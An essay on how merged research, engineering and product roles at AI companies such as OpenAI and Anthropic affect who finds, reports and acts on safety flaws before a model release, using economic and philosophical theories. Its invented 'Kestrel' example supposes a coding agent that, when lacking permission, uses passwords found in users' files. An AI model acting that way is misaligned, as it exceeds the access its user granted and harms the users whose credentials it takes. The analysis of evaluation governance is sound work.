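# Merged research, product and engineering roles in AI companies and accountability for safety

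## Merged roles and what it means to own a release decision

Companies that develop AI models divide their technical work roughly into research (finding better ways to train and use models), engineering (building and running the software and machines) and product work (turning a model into something people will use). Many technology companies give these jobs to different departments. At several well-known AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the roles have merged in the sense that the same people or teams now do two or all three of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are AI-native companies, meaning that their founders built them around AI models from the start.

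These companies also run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to judge whether it is safe to train further, use or release. A model might be good enough at hacking to help a criminal, or might ignore limits its user has set. Someone has to look for these problems, and someone has to make the release decision, which is the decision to let people use the model, either inside the company (internal deployment) or outside it.

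When a company merges roles, the people who evaluate a model may also have helped to train it. They know where to look for problems, but they may also badly want the model to ship, and if it later does harm, it can be hard to say who should explain why it was released. Whether the benefit outweighs these risks is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what the company has merged.

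### How far the merging has gone

The most visible sign of merged roles is a shared job title. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a person who invents learning algorithms and a person who keeps the computing cluster running may both be a "member of technical staff" (MTS), a title that Bell Labs already used in the 1920s. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the choice in a February 2023 post, which the Japanese technology editor Isshiki (一色) recounts in *なぜAI企業は社内で「ソフトウェアエンジニア」と呼ばなくなったのか*. The founders did not want to sort people into researchers and engineers, and the computer scientist Alan Kay told them that Xerox's research centre had used this title. Anthropic told applicants much the same in July 2025 on its recruiting page, *Join the team making AI safe*. It said that the boundary between research and engineering had "dissolved" and that hires in both fields shared the one title.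 By November 2026 the company had rewritten the page as *Shape how AI meets the world* and dropped the sentence about the job title, but kept the line that engineers do lots of research and researchers lots of engineering. Anthropic seems to have kept the job title too, since Isshiki found in September 2026 that its official staff profiles often still gave just "MTS".

In December 2025, 39% of Anthropic's employees, 31% of OpenAI's and 26% of xAI's gave "member of technical staff" as their current position on LinkedIn, according to a count by Nick Bloom and a colleague at Stanford University. The New York Times reported the count, and Sky News Arabia's *مسمى وظيفي "غامض" ينتشر في شركات الـ AI.. فماذا يعني؟* relays it. Use of the title had grown by 50% during the year across those three companies and Microsoft AI. The percentages are shares of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers,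 so the share among technical staff is presumably much higher. The job titles are also self-reported.

xAI went about it differently, at least on paper. On 29 July 2025 an employee advertised for "researchers and engineers", and Musk replied, as NDTV reported, that the distinction was a "thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system" and that the company was deleting it. Everyone would be an engineer. It is safe to say that Musk announced this. Whether xAI carried it out is less clear: five months later a quarter of its people were calling themselves members of technical staff, which is not "researcher" but is not "engineer" either.

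A job title is weak evidence of what someone does. Isshiki argues that ranks and specialities still exist inside these companies but that the shared title hides them. OpenAI adds a note to job advertisements explaining that hires share an internal title, while "Senior Staff" in the advertisement indicates the experience it wants. Anthropic advertises for a "Research Engineer, Interpretability" but gives the person it hires a different title.

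*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) is the broadest attempt to compare duties rather than titles. It draws on public job descriptions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and concludes that research and engineering jobs now form a spectrum. For example, Amazon expects its "applied scientists" to write production code, and DeepMind wants research engineers who can design algorithms. The Anthropic entry rests on the company's own recruiting page and the Meta entry largely on one new hire's blog post, so neither is independent confirmation. Piskala concedes that such material can be aspirational and that he measured no outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that blurring the boundary between research and engineering has proven to be a competitive advantage.

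Insider accounts are better evidence of practice, though they cover only a small part of it. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer who left the company in mid-2025 described how it built its coding agent, Codex. Managers merged two teams, and about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people from sales and marketing and one product manager went from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks, tuning a custom model on the way. When they needed more help, two engineers from ChatGPT joined the next day. He says that whichever team plans to do the work typically makes the decisions at OpenAI. His list of the Codex team includes nobody whose job was safety, but this proves little because he never says who evaluated the model. Elsewhere he reports that a large number of people at OpenAI work on safety systems. He also describes a company that was still divided,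 with research, product engineering and sales working on very different time horizons.

Managers at both companies gave a similar account to the (sponsored) newsletter Engineering Leadership, in *How Companies Build AI-Native Engineering Teams*. At OpenAI, teams of two to four engineers take a project from the idea through launch to maintenance, with about one product manager for every thirty engineers. Anthropic's platform teams look more traditional, with five to eight engineers, a product manager, a designer and an engineering manager, but they have no dedicated quality-assurance engineer, so anyone on the team does the testing. This is a documented case of a team that builds software taking over the job of checking it, although checking that software works is a different job from assessing whether a model is dangerous. A job advertisement suggests that roles are also merging in work closer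 to safety. Anthropic sought someone for its Societal Impacts team who would help to study the effects of the company's systems and also ship changes to its models and products.

Anthropic and OpenAI still keep specialists and are hiring more of them. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles open in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI; sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. These figures cover open posts rather than current staff, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. They also do not measure merging, since a "research engineer" post counts once however mixed the job is. They do suggest that roles are merging in the technical core of companies that are otherwise adding departments.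 Some posts are also still specifically for safety. IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* that in May 2026 OpenAI was offering up to $445,000 for a researcher in its Preparedness team to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves.

Research and engineering have largely merged at OpenAI and Anthropic, and product work has joined them on some teams. Job titles and job advertisements provide almost no conclusive evidence about how the companies organize safety evaluation.

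### Why companies do it

The usual argument for merging roles is that handovers take time and lose knowledge. In a divided company, a researcher finishes a method and passes it to engineers, who rebuild it and pass it to whoever deploys it. In a mixed team, Piskala argues, engineers can try an idea at realistic scale as soon as it exists and take problems back to the researcher at once. He borrows an example from the research engineer Akihiro Matsukawa. Suppose a training run is slow because hundreds of machines keep stopping to synchronise. The team could write better networking code, or it could change the learning algorithm so that the machines synchronise less often and correct for the difference. Only someone who understands both networking and the algorithm can choose well between these remedies.

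AI tools are a newer reason to merge roles. Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the study found that code commits per engineer had reached about five times their level of six months before, and that hiring managers had come to stress autonomy and judgment over specific technical expertise. Engineers in the study said they were becoming "leaders and managers of agents", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. If an agent can write the database code, a researcher no longer needs a database engineer to get a prototype running. But Anthropic also notes in the study that more code is not necessarily better code, and somebody still has to read it.

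Other motives, such as status and secrecy, have little to do with speed. Brockman and Musk were both talking about status. On secrecy, Isshiki notes that a rival can work out exactly whom to poach from a title such as "Senior Staff Research Engineer, Pretraining" but learns almost nothing from "member of technical staff". Regulators and journalists learn almost nothing from it either. Sandra Melhem, a human-resources manager quoted by Sky News Arabia, thinks companies find that useful at a time when an individual title can expose its holder to legal action. She is an outsider inferring their motive, and she offers no evidence from inside a company.

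A reader's comment on Engineering Leadership illustrates the drawback of merging roles. Writing from the financial-services side, the reader said that separated duties, change approvals and audit trails are the control, not a drag on the work.

### Four meanings of "own"

People in these accounts often talk about ownership. OpenAI's project teams have an owner, and Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to take "ownership of complete product areas". Piskala writes that in a mixed team, "the team as a whole owns the outcome". The word covers at least four different relations between a person and a release.

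A person can do a task, such as running a test. A person who is responsible for the task has the job of seeing that it gets done properly, whoever does it. A person who is accountable for a decision has a duty to explain and justify it to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. A person who holds a decision right has the recognised power to approve, delay or stop the release. Someone may hold only some of these powers, and be able to delay a launch by two weeks but not stop it.

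OpenAI gives every project a "directly responsible individual", who, according to Engineering Leadership, works as technical lead, makes the project's decisions and deals with its stakeholders. This description does not make clear whether that person can launch a model over a safety objection, or to whom they would have to justify doing so. Similarly, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness in February 2026, the advertised job made him responsible for seeing that the company develops and deploys its systems safely, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). That responsibility does not by itself give him the power to stop a release.

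"Accountable" is also used loosely. Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, writes that agents speed up the work while humans stay "fully accountable for every line that ships". In the strict sense, that would require a person who can explain each line, another person entitled to demand the explanation, and some consequence if the explanation is bad. Anthropic calls building trustworthy systems "our collective responsibility" and tells recruits that when something urgent needs doing "the right person to do it is probably you". That language is fine as encouragement to act, and nobody should expect a recruiting page to assign decision rights, but when a duty falls on everybody, an investigator has no particular person to question.

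Mismatches between these relations cause much of the trouble. Someone who is accountable without a decision right takes the blame for other people's choices, and someone who has a decision right but isn't accountable can risk other people's safety without facing consequences.

### From the first test to the last log file

A model release involves at least eight pieces of work, and a different person could own each.

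First, somebody chooses which risks to test, and any risk left out goes untested. Companies usually start from a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. But frameworks cover broad fields such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and someone still has to notice that a particular model can now, for example, browse the internet unattended. A central safety group, the model's research lead, a product manager or an outside body could make the choice.

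The next step is to design the tests. The designer turns a concern such as "might help with hacking" into tasks, tools and a scoring rule, and preferably sets a threshold before seeing results. This takes much the same skill as making models more capable, because a model that fails with clumsy tools may succeed with good ones. Safety specialists, the researchers who trained the model, or both together can own this step.

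Running the tests requires computing time and access to the right version of the model, so whoever grants those can influence the result. If a behaviour occurs in one run out of a hundred, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.99ⁿ, or about 60% for 50 runs and 13% for 200. A manager who cuts the budget from 200 runs to 50 has therefore made a safety decision, perhaps without realising it.

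Someone must then interpret the results. Two bad runs in 200 may reflect a dangerous tendency or a fault in the scoring software. An evaluator, a research lead or a review panel could decide which, and this step is the hardest for an outsider to check afterwards.

Whether the safeguards work is a separate question from what the model can do. A model that can write malware may still be fit for release if filters and monitoring stop people from using it that way. The engineers who built the filters understand them best but also have the most reason to believe in them, so a security team whose job is to attack the filters could own the judgment instead.

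Somebody then writes a recommendation, often a few pages that summarize weeks of work. The person who makes the release decision may read nothing else. A head of safety or the head of the team that built the model could sign the recommendation.

A product head, the chief executive, a committee or the board may make the release decision, and can choose full release, limited access, delay or cancellation. A decision-maker who has already promised customers a date has fewer options in practice than their formal authority allows.

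After release, somebody has to read logs and user reports, repeat tests, and withdraw the model if necessary. An operations or abuse team can do this. If the builders are responsible for this work, they may already have moved on to the next model.

### Finding, reporting and acting

For a flaw to stop a release, someone must find it, someone must report it to a person with power, and that person must act. All three conditions have to hold, so the chances multiply:

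$$P(\text{stop}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{find}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{report})$$

Choosing risks, designing tests and running them bear on finding. Interpretation belongs partly to finding and partly to reporting, because an evaluator who explains a result away has nothing left to report. The judgment on safeguards and the recommendation settle what reaches the decider. Watching after release starts the chain again, with the difference that users may now be the ones who find the flaw. (The formula concerns real flaws only. A company that blocked every release would score a perfect 1 and ship nothing.)

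Discussions of merged roles often conflate changes that affect different parts of this chain. Giving researchers and engineers the same title does not by itself change anyone's tasks or manager. It mainly affects outsiders, who can no longer tell from a staff list who tested a model and who built it.

Embedded safety specialists, by contrast, work in the teams that build the models or report through those teams. This should help them find flaws, because they hear about new features early. But they may be slower to raise those flaws, because the bad news affects their colleagues and, if they report through the team, their own manager.

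When a company moves a whole safety department under the head of research, the department can keep its staff, budget and offices, and its evaluators may remain as separate from the model builders as before. But it is no longer a separate safety function, because its findings now reach the top of the company through someone whose main job is to produce models.

A company can make any one of these changes without the others. OpenAI has used the shared title since its founding and still recruits for a distinct Preparedness team. A firm with traditional job titles could place a safety specialist in every product group, and an evaluator can work alongside the builders every day while a separate head of safety sets her pay. Headlines about "merging" seldom make clear which of these changes a company has made.

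### One invented release, twice

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, which we'll call Kestrel. In about one in a hundred runs where it lacks permission for something, Kestrel uses passwords it finds in the user's files.

| Step | Separate arrangement | Embedded arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Head of safety | Head of the Kestrel team |
| Designing the tests | Evaluators in the safety department | Evaluator on the Kestrel team |
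| Running the tests | The same evaluators, on a copy the team hands over | The same evaluator, on each new version |
| Interpreting the results | Lead evaluator in the safety department | Evaluator and head of the Kestrel team |
| Judging the safeguards | Security specialist in the safety department | The engineer who built them |
| Recommending | Head of safety | Head of the Kestrel team |
| Deciding | Chief executive | Chief executive |
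| Watching after release | Operations staff under the head of safety | The Kestrel team |

In the separate arrangement, the safety department gets its copy of the model ten days before launch. Since the two sides last spoke, the Kestrel team has added a feature that lets the agent work overnight among the user's own files. It doesn't occur to anyone to mention this, though nobody is concealing it. The evaluators' test machine contains no passwords, so 200 runs turn up nothing, and the chain breaks at finding. The head of safety truthfully reports no finding, and the chief executive releases the model.

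In the embedded arrangement, the evaluator is in the room when an engineer proposes the overnight feature. That afternoon she plants some passwords on a test machine and sees Kestrel use them in two runs out of 200. She tells the head of the team, who writes her performance review and has promised a launch date. He wonders whether the test is realistic. An engineer adds an instruction telling the model to leave passwords alone, and the evaluator runs 50 more tests, all clean. As the arithmetic above shows, that would happen about 60% of the time even if the instruction did nothing. Nobody lies, but the chain breaks at reporting, when the chief executive receives the recommendation "credential issue found and fixed".

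As an invented example, a separate department might have a 50% chance of finding such a flaw and a 90% chance of reporting what it finds, while an embedded evaluator has a 90% chance of finding it and a 50% chance of reporting it. If the chief executive acts on 80% of reports, either arrangement stops the release 36% of the time. A company that managed 90% on both would reach about 65%. The obvious way to try is to keep the evaluator on the Kestrel team but have the head of safety review her work and let her send results straight to the chief executive. It is unclear whether this would get near 90%, since she would still work alongside the people whose launch she would be delaying. It also doesn't make the chief executive more likely to act on a report. If only the chief executive can stop a release and wants this one to go ahead, even a perfect report won't stop it, so the head of safety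 would also need the right to delay a release.

When customers find out about the passwords, the board will want an explanation. In the separate arrangement, the head of safety can point out that nobody told her about the overnight feature, and the head of the Kestrel team can point out that testing was the head of safety's job. In the embedded arrangement, the head of the Kestrel team is the one obvious person to question, and also wrote the summary the board will read.

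## Theories of shared work and responsibility

In the invented Kestrel case, the board faced either two department heads who blamed each other or one team head who had written the summary himself. Philosophers and economists were debating similar situations long before coding agents existed. They were writing about civil servants, schoolteachers, salespeople and company boards, so their arguments don't always apply to AI companies. Three of the arguments suggest that merging roles does harm, and two suggest that it helps.

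### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to a single policy.

Thompson thinks the two usual responses distort the idea of responsibility. One is to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, though that person may be a chief executive who read an honest but incomplete summary. The other is to blame the whole group, which treats the engineer who wrote Kestrel's overnight feature and the designer who drew its icon as equally at fault. Piskala's statement that in mixed teams "the team as a whole owns the outcome" is a response of the second kind.

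Thompson prefers to judge people individually, using a causal test and a volitional test. Roughly, a person meets the first if her act or omission helped cause the outcome, and the second if she acted knowingly and freely.

Whether one person caused a release can depend on the company's voting rules. Suppose five people approve a release unanimously when a majority would have been enough. Each can say that her vote made no difference, because the model would still have gone out if she had voted no. If each of the five has a veto, none of them can say this, because any one of them could have stopped the release. A looser causal test would also count the voters under majority rule as causes, since together they caused the release. A company can therefore make responsibility clearer by changing its approval rule, without reorganizing its teams.

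Merging roles matters for the volitional question, where it has two opposing effects. In a divided company, the standard excuse is ignorance, as when the head of safety didn't know about the overnight feature. People on a merged team know more about each other's work, so fewer of them can plead ignorance. But it may be harder to establish afterwards who did what, particularly if everybody edited the test scripts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that technology makes this worse, because people and machines share the tasks. People can also excuse software failures on the grounds that everybody expects bugs.

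Merged roles therefore do not necessarily create the problem of many hands. If a single researcher trains a model, tests it and recommends its release, an investigator can easily identify her. The problem arises when a dozen people share all of those tasks and nobody has recorded who had the final say on each. A board can also ask whoever divided the work that way to justify the decision. Thompson later addressed the problem for complex organisations generally in *Designing Responsibility* (2017).

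This is an argument about when blame is fair. To predict from it that merged teams release more dangerous models, one must also assume that people take less care when they expect to escape blame. Laboratory experiments can test this psychological claim, but philosophy can't.

### One worker, two tasks

The main economic argument applies even when it is clear who is to blame. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when some are easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores will teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

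Here is a version with invented numbers, which are not in the original paper. An employee at an AI company divides her effort between shipping, $s$, and checking, $v$. She earns 10 for each unit of shipping and 4 for each unit of checking, where "earns" can include promotion and praise as well as money. Her effort costs her $(s+v)^2/2$, so only the total tires her out. She chooses $s$ and $v$ to maximise

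$$10s + 4v - \frac{(s+v)^2}{2}.$$

If she moves one unit of effort from checking to shipping, she is just as tired but earns 6 more, so she never checks anything. She adds shipping effort until the burden of another unit equals the pay for it, which happens at $s = 10$. If two specialists take one task each, with the same pay rates and the same burden of effort, the shipper maximises $10s - s^2/2$ and chooses 10, while the checker maximises $4v - v^2/2$ and chooses 4.

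This comparison unfairly favors separation because the second case has an extra worker. If the company hired two people and let both do both tasks, each would do 10 units of shipping and no checking, for a total of 20 units of shipping. Splitting the jobs gives up 10 units of shipping to gain 4 of checking. Suppose each unit of shipping is worth 10 to the company and each unit of checking is worth $b$. After subtracting the cost of effort, two generalists produce a net value of $200 - 100 = 100$, and two specialists produce $100 + 4b - 58$. The split is worthwhile only if $b$ is more than 14.5, which is over three times what the company pays for a unit of checking.

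Checking may well be valuable enough to justify splitting the jobs. The first few units of checking probably find the worst problems, and for some models, doing no checking at all is a risk that no amount of shipping makes up for. But the case for splitting the jobs depends on this judgment about value, which can't be derived from the incentive calculations.

If checking also paid 10, a single worker would put in 10 units in total and wouldn't care how she divided them. Her manager could ask for a split of 6 and 4 and get it, so merging the roles would no longer create an incentive problem.

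Equal pay is difficult because checking is hard to measure. A product launch is easy to observe, but a report with no findings can result from good checking of a safe model or from no checking at all. If the company ties pay to a poor measure, the employee's income depends partly on chance, and the company has to compensate her for that risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this compensation grows with the square of the pay rate, so raising the rate for checking from 4 to 10 makes the compensation 6.25 times as large. The company could instead pay for something it can count, such as the number of tests run, but employees would then have a reason to run many tests whether or not they were useful.

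Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if nobody can measure one of a worker's tasks and the work is worthless without it, the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus for the measurable task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. When neither task earns a bonus, they are willing to divide their time however the employer asks. A merged team on flat salaries might therefore check its own work well, but it would not if it were paid a bonus for launching.

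If the employer can divide the tasks between two people, three further results follow. No task should affect more than one person's pay. Tasks that are easy to measure should go into one job, and those that are hard to measure into the other. The person with the easily measured tasks should get stronger incentives and work harder. An AI company that applied these results would let engineers earn bonuses for launches, and would pay evaluators steady salaries and give them no launch work.

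Holmstrom and Milgrom support their general approach with other people's studies. Among electronics firms, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure individual sales. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit profit or sales incentives, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales. Both findings fit the idea that firms weaken incentives when they can't measure everything that matters. Neither addresses whether splitting a job improves the part that is hard to measure, which is the relevant question for safety evaluation.

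The weakest point for present purposes is the cost of effort. In the cost function $(s+v)^2/2$, every hour of shipping makes the next hour of checking more tiring. People who favour merged roles believe nearly the opposite: someone who has just built a feature finds it easier to test, because she already knows how it works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cost is instead

$$\frac{s^2 + v^2 - sv}{2}.$$

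The minus sign in front of $sv$ means each task makes the other easier. At the same pay rates of 10 and 4, one person doing both now chooses 16 units of shipping and 12 of checking. This is more of each than two specialists would do, since they still choose 10 and 4 because neither gets any help from the task she doesn't do.

Much of the disagreement is about whether doing one task makes the other easier or harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their teaching example to show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when the tasks help each other. But their analysis of job design assumes that all tasks compete equally for attention, which they list as a caveat. They also admit that the model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", since an employer can't always separate quality from output. Writing code probably helps a person find bugs in it the same day, but it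 is much less obvious that building a model helps a person carry out a month-long study of whether it would help someone build a weapon.

### Paying people to disagree

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, the ideal evaluator is fairly neutral, with a flat salary and no stake in the launch. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason to prefer people who take sides, based on how to get people to collect information in the first place. A simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, shows how it works.

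A company is running a small trial of a model. Strong evidence for the model would justify a full release, and strong evidence against it would justify cancelling it. If the company has neither kind of evidence, or has both, it continues the trial. Looking for each kind costs an investigator 1 unit and succeeds 30% of the time. The company can't see how hard anyone looked, so it can base pay only on the resulting decision.

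Suppose one neutral investigator must look for both kinds of evidence and gets a bonus whenever her findings end the trial one way or the other. If she looks on only one side, she earns the bonus 30% of the time. If she looks on both, she earns it when exactly one search succeeds, or $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because a second finding cancels the first. To make that search worth its cost of 1, the bonus has to be at least $1/0.12$, or about 8.3. At that bonus, the company pays $0.42 \times 8.3$, or about 3.5, on average.

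The company could instead hire two advocates and reward each only when the decision goes her way. Each wins when she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of about 4.8 is enough to make each of them search, and the company pays 2 on average for the pair. If each search succeeded half the time, a neutral investigator would gain nothing from making the second search, whatever the bonus. A neutral investigator who did find both kinds of evidence would also do better to hide one of them.

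A company could pay for evidence instead of decisions. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends this line of work to contracts that depend on the information provided. It concludes that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones, and that the decision-maker prefers partisan advocacy to the alternatives.

An AI company rarely has to pay anyone extra to argue for a launch, because the product team already does. It may lack someone who succeeds by finding good reasons to wait. An evaluator who shares in the team's launch bonus becomes another advocate for launching, and a neutral safety department only partly fills the gap. On this argument, the company should want someone whose role is closer to a prosecutor's, making the case against the launch.

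Opposition also has drawbacks. The calculation assumes that evidence is unambiguous once somebody produces it, but evaluation results often aren't. A sceptic whose bonus depends on cancelled releases has a strong incentive to present a fault in the scoring software as a dangerous tendency in the model. The two sides also need a roughly equal chance of finding evidence. A sceptic who gets an old copy of the model and a tenth of the computing time will lose most disputes, whether or not she is right.

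### Telling the monitor

The arguments on the other side are about what people tell the evaluator. Adams and Ferreira, in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (a 2005 working paper, published as a journal article in 2007), start from the fact that a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the board what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to interfere. He risks more by sharing information with a more independent board, so a company can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

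Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team leader at an AI company knows about an awkward feature of a model. He values good advice from a safety reviewer at 5 and a blocked launch at −20, so he will tell the reviewer about the feature if he thinks the chance of a block is below 25%. A friendly reviewer who blocks 20% of such launches will hear about it and stop 20% of them. A tough reviewer who would block 80% won't be told, so if she discovers the feature herself one time in ten, she will stop only 8%.

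The tough reviewer catches up once she can discover a quarter of these features unaided, since $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, and does better if she can discover more. How well the argument carries over from boards to safety staff therefore depends on how much an evaluator relies on what people choose to tell her. Outside directors learn about a company mostly from its managers. An evaluator can run the model herself, and if she can also read the code, design documents and training logs, she loses much less when the team leader withholds information. A company persuaded by Adams and Ferreira could give its evaluators better access without making them less tough.

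An AI company could also separate advice from monitoring. Adams and Ferreira compare companies that have a single board with those that have two, one to manage and one to supervise. Similarly, an AI company could have a safety adviser who sits with the team but can't block anything, and a separate reviewer who can. The team leader can then speak freely to the adviser, but only as long as he believes she won't pass on what he says. If she does, he will soon treat her as another monitor.

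All this assumes that people keep quiet on purpose, which nobody did in the Kestrel case. Melvin Conway's *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) is the relevant work on accidental silence. Conway, a computer scientist, argued that an organisation's design for a system will copy the organisation's own pattern of communication. This idea is now known as Conway's law. If four groups build a compiler, for example, it will probably have four parts.

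According to a summary of *How do committees invent*, Conway also drew the stronger conclusion that however a design team is organised, there are designs it can't effectively pursue, because the people who would have to talk to each other have no channel for it. Evaluations are designed too, so the same should apply to them. A safety department that speaks to the Kestrel team only once, ten days before launch, can't design a test around a feature added after that conversation, however skilled its evaluators are.

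This is the best theoretical argument for embedding evaluators, but it also implies a drawback. Nobody can talk to everybody, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the group. A team of 17, the size of the one that built Codex, has 136 pairs, and a department of 100 has 4,950. Conway himself objected to accounting that treats two people working for a year and a hundred people working for a week as equal resources. An evaluator who moves into the Kestrel team gains a channel to its engineers and probably loses some contact with evaluators on other teams. By Conway's own reasoning, her tests will then follow the Kestrel team's boundaries. They may miss a danger that arises only when Kestrel works together with another team's product, and she may never hear about a useful testing technique that a colleague elsewhere has found.

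Conway's law is also less well established than its name suggests. The Harvard Business Review rejected the paper in 1967, according to Conway because he had not proved his thesis, and the computing magazine Datamation published it the next year. Researchers have since compared the structure of software with the structure of the organisations that wrote it, but these comparisons don't directly show that evaluators who sit closer to builders find dangerous behaviour more often.

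### Weighing information against independence

The theories bear on different factors in the earlier formula, which multiplied the chances of finding a flaw, reporting it and acting on the report. Conway's argument and Adams and Ferreira's both concern finding flaws, and both favour embedding evaluators. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also concerns finding, but it counts against embedding if the embedded evaluator also has shipping work. *Advocates* is about finding and reporting. The problem of many hands mostly affects reporting and acting, because at those steps a person can assume that the matter belongs to somebody else.

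The two arrangements tied at 36% in the last section's example. With different flaws, the same company can get quite different results. Suppose an embedded evaluator reports 60% of what she finds, a separate department reports 90%, and the chief executive acts on 80% of reports from either. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Flaw and arrangement | Find | Report | Act | Stop the release |
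|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a late feature, separate | 30% | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Flaw in a late feature, embedded | 80% | 60% | 80% | 38% |
| Flaw that a standard test reveals, separate | 85% | 90% | 80% | 61% |
| Flaw that a standard test reveals, embedded | 90% | 60% | 80% | 43% |

Embedding works much better than a separate department for the late feature, where the outcome depends mostly on inside knowledge. The separate department does better with the flaw that a standard test reveals, because it would find that flaw without inside knowledge and is more willing to report it.

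Embedding cuts the reporting rate from 90% to 60%, so an embedded evaluator must be 1.5 times as likely to find a flaw for the same share of flaws to be reported. If the separate department already finds more than two thirds of some type of flaw, embedding can't match it for that type, because the evaluator would have to find more than 100% of the flaws. A company with good standard tests for hacking ability and poor ones for odd behaviour in new features would do well to organise the two kinds of evaluation differently.

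It could also use both arrangements on the same model. If the two evaluators succeed or fail independently, at least one report reaches the chief executive 62% of the time for the late feature and 89% of the time for the standard flaw. Given the 80% chance that the chief executive then stops the release, the overall chances of stopping it are 50% and 71%, higher than under either arrangement alone. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that two people should never share responsibility for a task, because the result assumes that one person's effort can simply replace another's, and two evaluators who know different things can't replace each other in that way. A more serious worry is that each evaluator makes less effort because the other is there, in which case their chances aren't independent and the gain shrinks.

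Multiplying the three chances also hides how they affect one another. Suppose a checker earns 5 per unit of checking, multiplied by the share of her reports that the chief executive acts on. If he acts on 80% of them, she earns 4 per unit and, with the same cost of effort as before, puts in 4 units. If he acts on 40%, she puts in 2. If her chance of finding a flaw is proportional to her effort, halving the share of reports he acts on also halves that chance, so the company stops only a quarter as many bad releases. Because evaluators who are ignored find fewer flaws, a company that ignores them may later sincerely conclude that they never find much.

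### Norms, reputation and people who care

Most of these calculations assume that people respond to little besides rewards and penalties, but real evaluators also have professional norms. A structural engineer may refuse to sign a drawing she thinks unsafe even if her employer would pay her to sign it, partly because she could lose her licence and partly because signing would violate the norms of her profession. AI evaluators have no comparable licence, but they can still have norms, such as writing down a threshold before seeing the results. Such norms make reporting more likely without any change to the company's structure. None of the theories above can show whether norms survive better among other evaluators in a separate department or in a mixed team.

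Concern for reputation can also make evaluators more cautious or less. An evaluator who approves a model that later does harm may find it hard to get another job in safety. But outsiders see launches more easily than they see disasters that didn't happen, so a reputation for delaying products may damage a career more. Reputation also depends on people knowing who did what, and colleagues in a small field usually know this better than outsiders.

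Finally, some people care about safety whether or not anyone pays them for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for unpaid effort, and in their teaching example they assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus. In their main model, though, a worker without incentives has no preference among her tasks, unlike someone who joined an AI company because she worries about AI.

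The single worker in the earlier example earned 10 for shipping and 4 for checking, and did no checking. Suppose she also values checking for its own sake, at an extra 12 per unit at first, falling by 2 with each unit she does. She then chooses 7 units of shipping and 3 of checking, which is nearly as much checking as the specialist did, with no second worker and no change in her pay rates. A company of such people could merge its roles and lose fairly little. But if the company raises the reward for shipping from 10 to 16, she stops checking altogether, although she cares about it as much as before.

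## Controlled experiments on shared responsibility and on who pays the evaluator

An employee who cares about safety may still not report a problem if she assumes that a colleague will. Experiments can test whether people do this, and whether evaluators report differently depending on who chooses and pays them. Experimenters assign people to arrangements at random, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the arrangement and not from the sort of person who prefers it. The participants in the experiments below were mostly students, accountants and pollution auditors. None of the experiments took place in an AI company, so the results apply to AI companies only by analogy, and some of the analogies are poor.

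### Waiting for someone else to report

People are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. In the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), 72 psychology students each sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the difficulties of college life. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. Darley and Latané varied how many other people each student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell someone.

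The main comparison included 52 women. Of the 13 who thought nobody else could hear the man, 11 (85%) reported the seizure before his voice cut out after about two minutes. Of the 26 who thought one other student was listening, 16 (62%) did so. Of the 13 who thought four others were listening, only 4 (31%) did.

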